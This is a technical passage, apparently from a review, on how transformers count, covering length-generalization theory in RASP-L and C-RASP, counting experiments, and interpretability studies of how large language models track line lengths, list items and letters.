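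**Mode** is a real counting task, since the model has to find the most frequent token. In the RASP-L program, each position counts the tokens so far that equal its own. For "abbcbacb" this gives [1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 4], and the program returns the letter with the highest count, "b". This works because a letter's running count reaches its total at the letter's last occurrence, so the highest count belongs to the most frequent letter.

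Parity becomes learnable when the model writes out steps that are easy to produce. In the last row of the table, each digit has a letter as its label. The model starts with + for even, then writes the label of each 1 followed by the opposite sign. At each step it only has to find the next 1 and flip the last sign. Another format, in which the model first wrote the sum of the digits modulo 10, produced no significant generalization, because the model still had to compute the whole sum at once. On the mode task, writing out steps made the results worse.

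### Stopping too early

Models can also seem to have learned a task but fail at it because they stop at a familiar length. Zhou and colleagues gave their reciting models random sequences to see which rule they followed. The models nearly always started with the right number and added 1 to the previous one, even at lengths they had never seen. Their main error was ending the sequence too early.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, found the same problem in small sequence-to-sequence transformers trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters, each an "a" or a "b". When the models had to copy a longer string, or swap its "a"s and "b"s, error rates quickly approached 100%, but the output was usually correct until it stopped. On strings shorter than 31 letters, models trained on one of these tasks made few or no errors.

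Reversal failed in both directions, and on longer strings even the beginning of the output was wrong. The reversal models had only one layer, while RASP's program needs two, but they were almost perfect on the ten lengths in training. The encoder of a sequence-to-sequence transformer normally has no causal mask, so access to the whole input was not enough to learn a rule for all lengths. With only ten lengths in the data, a rule that works just for those ten fits as well as a general one. Zhou and colleagues also found no generalization in their reciting task when all the training sequences had the same length.

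### From a conjecture to a theorem

The RASP-L conjecture was hard to prove because Zhou and colleagues had not fully formalized the language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP and proved that an idealized form of training generalizes on every task a C-RASP program can express.

Their training procedure works as follows for each length n:

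1. Consider all causal transformers with room for n tokens whose computations don't depend on where in the context the input starts.
2. Keep those that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2.
3. Among these, choose one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the layers, heads, numerical precision, weight sizes and a term for attention between distant positions.

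By the theorem, if the task has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer, fitted to inputs up to length n/2, is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Suppose one of them reports the majority correctly up to 300 letters and then always answers "a". It remains a candidate while n/2 is at most 300 and is eliminated soon after that. Every wrong algorithm fails at some length, and because there are finitely many, only correct ones remain once n is large enough.

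For transformers with learned position vectors, the C-RASP programs may also test for a repeating pattern in positions, such as whether a position is even, and refer to nearby tokens, such as the previous one. For transformers without positional encodings, the programs must be plain C-RASP. The theory therefore guarantees generalization for recognizing strings of even length only if the model has position vectors, which aren't required for majority or balanced brackets of one type.

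No such program copies arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove that any model covered by the theorem can process the second half of a string using only about log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of the first half. But copying a random string of N 0s and 1s requires all N bits. Copying a string without repeated tokens is easier because the model can find the current token in the original and output the one after it.

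The researchers tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The models generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 regular languages that have a C-RASP program and failed to on the four that provably have none. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. The researchers chose model sizes and training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results for lengths of 101 to 150 are a fair test.

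### Counting changes instead of finding the last one

Generalization fails on parity, as expected from its history, and also on the flip-flop language, which looks much easier. In this language, "b" switches a lamp on, "a" switches it off and "e" leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether the lamp is on at the end. The answer depends only on the last letter that isn't an "e". A transformer with hard attention can find that letter with one head, and a recurrent network only has to remember one bit.

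C-RASP can't express this task. The strings "abeee" and "baeee" contain the same number of each letter, but the lamp is on after the first and off after the second. A program that can look back only a fixed number of positions fails once there are enough "e"s. Huang and colleagues prove that more elaborate combinations of counts don't solve the problem either.

The difficulty disappears if every switch changes the lamp's state. Then the number of times it went on, minus the number of times it went off, shows whether it is on now. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, use this distinction to predict when a transformer can check whether a plan, a sequence of actions, is valid and reaches its goal. In one of their examples, the actions put coloured balls into a bag or remove all balls of one colour:

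| Actions | Additions minus removals | Is red in the bag? |
|---|---|---|
| add red, remove red, add red | 2 − 1 = 1 | Yes |
| add red, add red, remove red | 2 − 1 = 1 | No |

If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there, the second plan is invalid, and counting gives the right answer for every valid plan. If the rules allow it, the model has to find the last action that affected red, which is the flip-flop task. Kraus and colleagues use the same idea when they have a model write down only the changes to a Turing machine's tape.

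Longer plans may also involve new objects, but C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet. Sarrof and colleagues therefore add an operation that checks whether two object names match, even if the names weren't specified in advance. They prove a similar guarantee for inputs that grow in both length and vocabulary.

In the experiments, models were trained to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every action had to change the state, but fell with length when redundant actions were allowed. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, so whether a light is on depends on whether it and its neighbours have been pressed an odd number of times in total. Judging a plan therefore requires computing parity, and accuracy was at chance level. The same puzzle became solvable when each action specified the current state of the lights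 it would toggle. Pressing a corner light then becomes eight different actions, because it toggles three lights that can each be on or off, but the model can count how often each light went on and off.

#### Two almost identical languages

For most tasks, someone has to find a C-RASP program or prove that none exists. For regular languages, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether there is one. The paper also shows that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that can be built from brackets nested to a limited depth.

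Among their examples, C-RASP can express the language of all sequences of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not the very similar language of all sequences of "ab" and "aabb".

To see why, subtract the number of "b"s so far from the number of "a"s. In the first language, this balance falls to −1 only inside "bbaa", and then it must fall to −2 exactly once before it returns to 0. The mistake in "bbab" therefore shows up in the counts, with one fall to −1 and two falls to −2. In the second language, a rise to 1 may or may not lead to a rise to 2, so earlier "ab" blocks can hide a mistake:

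| | ababaabbaa | abababaaba |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rises to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct so far? | Yes | No |

The second string's last letter is wrong because "aab" must continue with "b". None of the counts in the table shows this. Detecting the error requires identifying the letter just before it, and plain C-RASP has no general way to do that without positional encodings.

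Yang and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 500. After every letter, the models had to track the state of the machine that recognises the language. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but usually dropped sharply soon after 50 letters on the others.

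The main results show the best run for each language. The researchers chose the model size by its accuracy on the longest test strings and tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect on the training lengths. This selection makes the failures outside C-RASP more convincing, since even the best runs failed. For languages in C-RASP, the results show that training can find a general solution, but not that a typical run will find one.

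### What the guarantees leave out

The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't give the size of N₀. A model may need training inputs of 50 tokens or 50 million before the guarantee applies, and if its training inputs are too short, it may fail on longer ones. According to Sarrof and colleagues, Izzo and colleagues (2026) have since derived bounds on the necessary training length.

Real training also differs from the idealized procedure. The theorem assumes a model that fits every possible input up to length n/2, but there are more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 binary digits, far more than any real dataset could cover. It also assumes that the procedure finds a nearly minimal solution, while gradient descent improves the weights step by step and may not reach one. Normal training doesn't use the complexity measure, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect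 on attention between distant positions. Their transformers also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. The proof covers only models with learned position vectors or no positional encodings, so it doesn't apply to the many language models that use rotary encodings.

The theorem doesn't rule out that a model generalizes from length n/2 to length n on a task with no C-RASP program. The evidence that models fail to generalize on such tasks comes mainly from experiments, so it is weaker than the evidence that they generalize on tasks with a C-RASP program.

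*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) studies how many training examples are needed to learn a C-RASP program. It replaces gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network makes no errors on the training data. For a program that fits into a small transformer, the number of examples needed grows with the number of layers times the width of the larger network being trained. A general argument that doesn't use the program gives the number of layers times the width squared. For a width of 1,000, the second figure is roughly a thousand times larger, ignoring constants.

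This bound gives an actual rate, but only for test inputs from the same distribution as the training data, with the same maximum length, so it doesn't show that the model will work on longer inputs. The paper reports no experiments.

### Giving the count as a number

In C-RASP, the model uses counts to choose among a fixed set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", but a model that has to state the count needs a new number for every new length. Chang and Bisk tested whether transformers can learn to do this "inductively", meaning whether a model that has learned to count up to 50 objects, and has learned that 51 comes after 50, can recognise 51 objects.

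In their basic task, the input is all "a"s and the model has to output 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each number a single token. This is the running count of all tokens, which RASP's length program also returns under the causal mask. Unlike in the reciting task, the model doesn't receive its earlier answers as input, so it can't just add 1 to the last one.

The models had one, two or four layers and trained on sequences with up to 50 "a"s. The next table gives the accuracy of the four-layer models on the later positions of longer sequences, mostly from 51 to 100. The five columns stand for no positional encoding, sine and cosine waves, a learned vector per position, rotary encodings, and a single number added to each token's vector:

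| Task | None | Waves | Learned | Rotary | One number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count "a"s, knowing the order of the numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Count "a"s after learning to count "b"s to 100 | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Count on from a given number | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% |
| Count modulo 10 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Running count of each token | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 98% |
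| Running count of each token, modulo 4 | 92% | 98% | 97% | 40% | 55% |

In the first task, the models also learned to recite the numbers up to 100, but this didn't help them count. The models without positional encodings and those with rotary encodings reached only 2% accuracy even at the training lengths, which is what a model gets if it gives the same answer at all 50 positions. The "aaaa" problem occurs here too because the input had no BOS token. Rotary encodings don't help because they change only the queries and keys, not the values.

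With the other encodings, the models learned the training lengths perfectly. But training used random starting positions, so a token's position number did not equal its count, and no model could extend what it had learned to larger counts.

The second task is much easier for a model that has counted "b"s up to 100, since it has already linked every number to a quantity. Chang and Bisk treat this task as a check that counting is not tied to one kind of object. In the third task, which is the real test, the input starts with a number, say 30, and the model counts on from there. Training therefore includes all the numbers up to 100 but never more than 50 "a"s in one sequence. Only the four-layer rotary model did well, and it failed when test sequences were four times as long as training sequences.

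This difficulty is expected under RASP-L, because its programs can't convert a selector's width into an ordinary number or add that width to a starting value.

The fifth task is RASP's histogram under the causal mask. No token occurs more than ten times, so the counts don't get larger as the sequences get longer. Models without positional encodings did best overall, with 94% at two layers, where no other encoding exceeded 87%. Chang and Bisk suggest that the first token, which a causal model can recognise once the tokens differ, takes over the role of the BOS token. When they added a real BOS token, one layer was enough for models that encode position with waves or learned vectors. Rotary models still did poorly, probably because rotary encodings give more weight to recent tokens, while this task requires equal attention to all matching ones.

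For counting modulo 10, position vectors that repeat every ten positions are enough. This agrees with the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which only models with positional encodings can test for repeating patterns. The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a model that counts one letter modulo 4 can also solve parity. But these percentages are averages over single positions, and Huang and colleagues count a sequence as correct only if every position is correct. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy at each of 64 new positions would get only about 30% of sequences fully correct.

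All these figures are the best of five runs, each at its best point in training, so typical results are lower. Larger models aren't always more accurate. With waves, accuracy on the third task fell from 79% with two layers to 49% with four. The ranking of the encodings also depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that rotary encodings generalized worse than learned vectors on all the tasks they compared, including mode and reciting numbers.

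Chang and Bisk conclude that counting is not the simple building block that RASP treats it as. Their results don't contradict RASP, which claims only that a transformer can represent counting in one layer, but they show that training rarely finds a version that keeps working for larger numbers. Older recurrent networks had far less trouble, and a single-layer LSTM, which updates a memory after every token, generalized perfectly on all these tasks. The newer recurrent designs S4, Mamba and RWKV did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect the cause is the simpler memory updates that let these models train in parallel.

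## How large language models keep count internally

The small models in those experiments learned to count because they were trained on counting tasks. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where a count is only occasionally useful, but researchers have found running counts inside several of them. These counts are less exact than RASP's, and the models compute them differently.

### Deciding when to break a line

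Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

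In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. In a matching prompt about element 50, adding a space and "tin" brings the line to only 46, and the model writes the word.

The number of characters in the current line is a running count that restarts at every line break. The line width is the total for a whole line, which the model gets from earlier lines. A line-break token can attend to the whole line before it, so this total requires no future tokens.

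#### A count on a curve

After the model's second layer, a linear formula applied to the internal vectors predicts the character count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The model seems to represent the count in several dimensions, though, whereas RASP stores it as one number. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation.

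They also found ten features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors. Each feature responds to a range of counts. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and the next to about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider for larger counts. Probes that estimate the exact count are typically off by about five characters, so the representation is approximate.

The curve represents 150 counts in only a few dimensions, while keeping the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts reasonably far apart. On a straight line, either the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

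#### The heads that count

Attention contributes about four times as much to the count as the feed-forward networks do. As a simplified model, Gurnee and colleagues describe a single head that counts with the help of the last line break. If j tokens have followed the break, the head works like this:

```
attention on the line break  = 1 - α·j
attention on each token      = α
output                       = α · (number of characters in the j tokens)
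```

The line break has a value of 0, and every other token's value is its number of characters. After "the" and " cat", the output is 7α. The line break has the same role as RASP's BOS token, but the head doesn't have to compute a reciprocal because its output is proportional to the count. Softmax produces roughly this pattern when the line break has a much higher weight than all the later tokens combined. Shaffy and colleagues analysed this method, which works for at most 1/α tokens.

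The real heads also use the line break as a default target, but each covers only part of the line. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output indicates about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

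Other heads switch at different distances from the line break. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. RASP would need one head, because its feed-forward network can turn the average into any function of the count. In the language model, the curve has to come mostly from attention. Each head in the first layer contributes almost a straight line, and the outputs form a curve only when they are added together.

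#### Comparing the count with the line width

Line-break tokens carry the width of the line they end, on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues identified "boundary heads" that compare this width with the current count. In RASP's notation, such a head does something like this:

```
near_end = select(line_width, char_count + offset, ==)
```

The key position is an earlier line break, and the query position is the current token. The head attends strongly to the line break when the current count is slightly below the line width.

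The curves make this comparison possible. If each count is a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to the count, the dot product of two points depends on the angle between them and is highest when they coincide. If the head rotates one set of points by a fixed angle, the highest score moves to pairs a few characters apart. With plain numbers, the score would be the count times the width, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

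Before the head transforms them, the vectors for a count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-matching pairs have a similarity close to 1, and the count and the width in each of these pairs differ by the offset.

The output of a single boundary head would be ambiguous. For example, the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum distinguishes all the relevant distances.

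Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the word the model predicts next. These two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary scored 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its errors come from wrong predictions of the next word.

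#### Changing the count

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count inside the model. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the part of the vectors that encodes 42 characters with the average for another count. Replacing only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

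They also found that inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction of a line break. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line count may need to start, and some counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Most of 180 other two-character sequences had only a moderate effect, and many of those with the strongest effects came from code. The RASP program does not have this weakness because it marks its starting point by an exact rule.

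It is less clear whether the shape of the curve itself matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a model for line breaking. Training on the task itself left an error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 when the model was trained to arrange its counts on an idealized helix. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-wrapping test on openly available models, finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

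### Counting the items in a list

When asked how many items a list contains, a model could count them after reading the question or use a count it already has. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with lists of one to nine items, such as "apple, apple, apple", followed by a question asking how many items there were.

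Setting the list's internal vectors to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.73 on average, while zeroing the question's vectors lowered it by only 0.03. Zeroing just the last item's vectors lowered it by 0.95. The model therefore stores the total mostly at the last item, where the running count equals the total. Since the question came after the list, the model had counted the items before processing the question.

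Hasani and colleagues tested what each item's vector encodes by copying it onto a placeholder in a new prompt and asking the model for the number there, a technique called patching. With identical items, the model gave the item's position in the list with a probability of about 1 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. With different items, the probability was only 0.57 for the fifth and 0.12 for the ninth. The model also relies on separators such as commas to keep count.

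Another experiment suggests that each item continues the count from the items before it. The researchers took the last k items of a list with N items and patched them into the first k places of another list. The next item then carried the number N + 1 instead of k + 1. By contrast, every position in RASP's masked counting program counts all the matching tokens from scratch.

If a model counts by passing a counter along, with each item adding 1 to the count of the one before, every further item needs another layer, because an item can only use what earlier items computed in earlier layers. The results are consistent with this, since small counts become distinguishable in early layers and larger ones only in deeper layers. RASP's program, by contrast, produces every count in the same layer.

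*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also attributes errors on large counts to the limited number of layers. Its remedy is to split a large counting problem into smaller ones that the model can solve.

#### Items scattered through a long text

The last item in a list is easy to find. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead hid up to 20 short records in long passages and asked models to count them. They examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in detail, using passages of about 10,000 tokens.

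When the models answered directly, the vectors at the end of each record encoded its running number, but not very clearly. A linear formula recovered the number with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma, but a classifier identified the exact number, from 1 to 10, only 46% and 40% of the time, respectively. Shifting the vectors along the direction found by the linear formula did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer.

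The position that produces the answer then collects information from many records at once. On average, the most important heads spread their attention over about 80% of the records. Disabling these heads changed the answer by 54.5% in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers.

This resembles RASP's even averaging, but the heads average vectors that already contain running numbers. The average of the numbers 1 to N is (N + 1)/2, so in principle such a head could supply the total without taking a reciprocal. The experiments show that the heads matter, but not that they do this arithmetic. The model's representations of the counts are also unevenly spaced, with neighbouring counts lying closer together as the counts grow.

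### Wrong answers despite a readable count

Several studies report that a model's vectors encode the right count even when its answer is wrong. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10, but Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

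Probes still predicted the word count almost perfectly in the models that failed. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers mainly to feed-forward networks about 85% to 93% of the way through the layers. These networks replaced the leading candidate with a fixed wrong number. Disabling that network in Llama 3.2 1B changed some of the wrong answers but corrected none of them.

The probe result is weaker evidence of counting than it looks, because a probe could recover the number from the position of the last token alone. The wording around the list was always the same and each "apple" was one token, so each additional "apple" moved the end of the prompt by one position. Haviv and colleagues found that causal models represent position anyway, so the models may not have counted the "apple"s at all.

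Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, compared seven larger models on 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items:

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number |
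| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |

In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11. This does not look like a gradual loss of precision. If averaging blurred the count, lists of 11 would be only slightly harder than lists of 10.

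When the models were wrong, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Token position may have helped this probe too, since the wording was fixed and most common words probably take one token each.

If the right count is present, changing a late layer might correct the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the output of a late feed-forward network at half strength. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of error. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the change also broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84).

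Errors may also arise when the model turns a count into scores for output tokens. According to Ait Hou and colleagues, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) finds that the directions that encode counts do not line up with those the model uses to output digits. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues find a similar problem in single-digit counting.

### Letters inside tokens

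Letter counting adds a difficulty because the model does not receive the letters. A well-known example is counting the "r"s in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reported a significant failure rate when GPT-4o counted the "r"s in 7,790 words.

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the model receives three token numbers, which don't show how each token is spelled. Splitting text into tokens hides more letters in English than in random text. The English samples in *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tests, have about 3.2 characters per token, and the random ones have 1.9.

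However, a model can learn the spelling of its tokens. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of "r"s in a word is the sum of the "r" counts of its tokens, here 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the count for every token and add the counts up. In RASP terms, one head with a BOS token can do the adding, as in the imitation of RASPy's sums.

The line-break study shows that models do learn facts of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives no information about how many characters a token has, but its token vectors vary systematically with token length, and the counting heads use this variation.

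Tokenization still affects accuracy. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that models did not meaningfully count letters in strings with ordinary tokenization. Models could count when the letters were separated and they wrote out their steps, but they were 3 to 14% more accurate on rare letters than on common ones.

Tokenization is not the only cause of errors, though. In *CharBench* (2025), where models averaged 50.3%, counting accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the text. Ait Hou and colleagues tested models on counting list items rather than letters, and random strings were easier for all seven models even though they took about four times as many tokens per item. Answers can also go wrong after the counting is done. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Venkatesh reports that Llama and Qwen models encode the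 correct letter count early and suppress it in later layers.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, avoided the tokenization problem by sending seven models one letter per message. After 20 to 60 letters, the models had to say which of two target letters had occurred more often. This is the majority task, which a single attention head can solve by spreading its attention evenly. Yet when the models answered directly, they mostly gave the right answer a probability no better than chance. Their answers depended far too much on the last few letters.

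### Accuracy with and without written counts

Current models count much better if they write out their reasoning first. Shan and colleagues tested 12 pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning modes from recent model families, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% when there were 3 records to count, 30% when there were 10 and 0% when there were 20. Across all counts and passages of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

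Long passages remain difficult. With five records, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 20,000. Accuracy for the version that answered directly fell from 73% to 17%.

While reasoning, a model usually lists the records one by one, so at each step it only has to find the next record instead of averaging over all of them. The running count is also easier to identify from the written items than from the records in the passage. On the same ten-record passages, a classifier identified it 98% of the time from Qwen's written items, compared with 46% from the records.

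This count persists when the model doesn't number the items. Shan and colleagues copied the internal vectors from the end of one item in an unnumbered list to the end of the item before it. The model then usually skipped an item and continued from there (24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma). The vectors also contain information about the item itself, so the model may have been relying on the last item it found as well as a number.

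By the time the model answers, it depends on the list it has written. Deleting the vectors of the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Deleting the vectors of the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

Mistakes can still accumulate. If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, the model lists all 20 records correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Longer passages make each step less reliable, and this affects large counts most.

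Reasoning also helped in the majority task, where it made each letter's influence on the answer nearly equal, as the task requires. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts. The amount of reasoning grew with the number of letters. When models played ten games in a row and learned after each one whether they had been right, their direct answers became less accurate and more confident.

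*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that explicit reasoning, rather than model size or fine-tuning, makes letter counting reliable. Most of the models in these 2026 tests have at most about 35 billion parameters, so their scores do not show how well the strongest commercial systems count.

### Predicting the length of an answer

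A model's internal vectors can also contain information about text it has not written yet. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vectors that models compute for a prompt, before the answer begins. The probes could estimate properties of the whole answer, including its length and number of reasoning steps. Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning.

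This does not conflict with the proof about "ab" and "abc", because the estimate uses only the prompt. Replacing the answer with a longer one would not change the vectors at the prompt, so the estimate would stay the same.

A probe can also make a rough estimate of an answer's length from the type of request, without detecting a detailed plan. A request for an essay usually leads to a longer answer than a yes-or-no question.

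The line-break example contains two predictions of this kind. At "called", Claude 3.5 Haiku already represents "aluminum" as the likely next word and uses its length. It also estimates the maximum length of the current line from the lines before it. If the paragraph had ended right after "called", both predictions would have been wrong, but the vectors at "called" would have been exactly the same.
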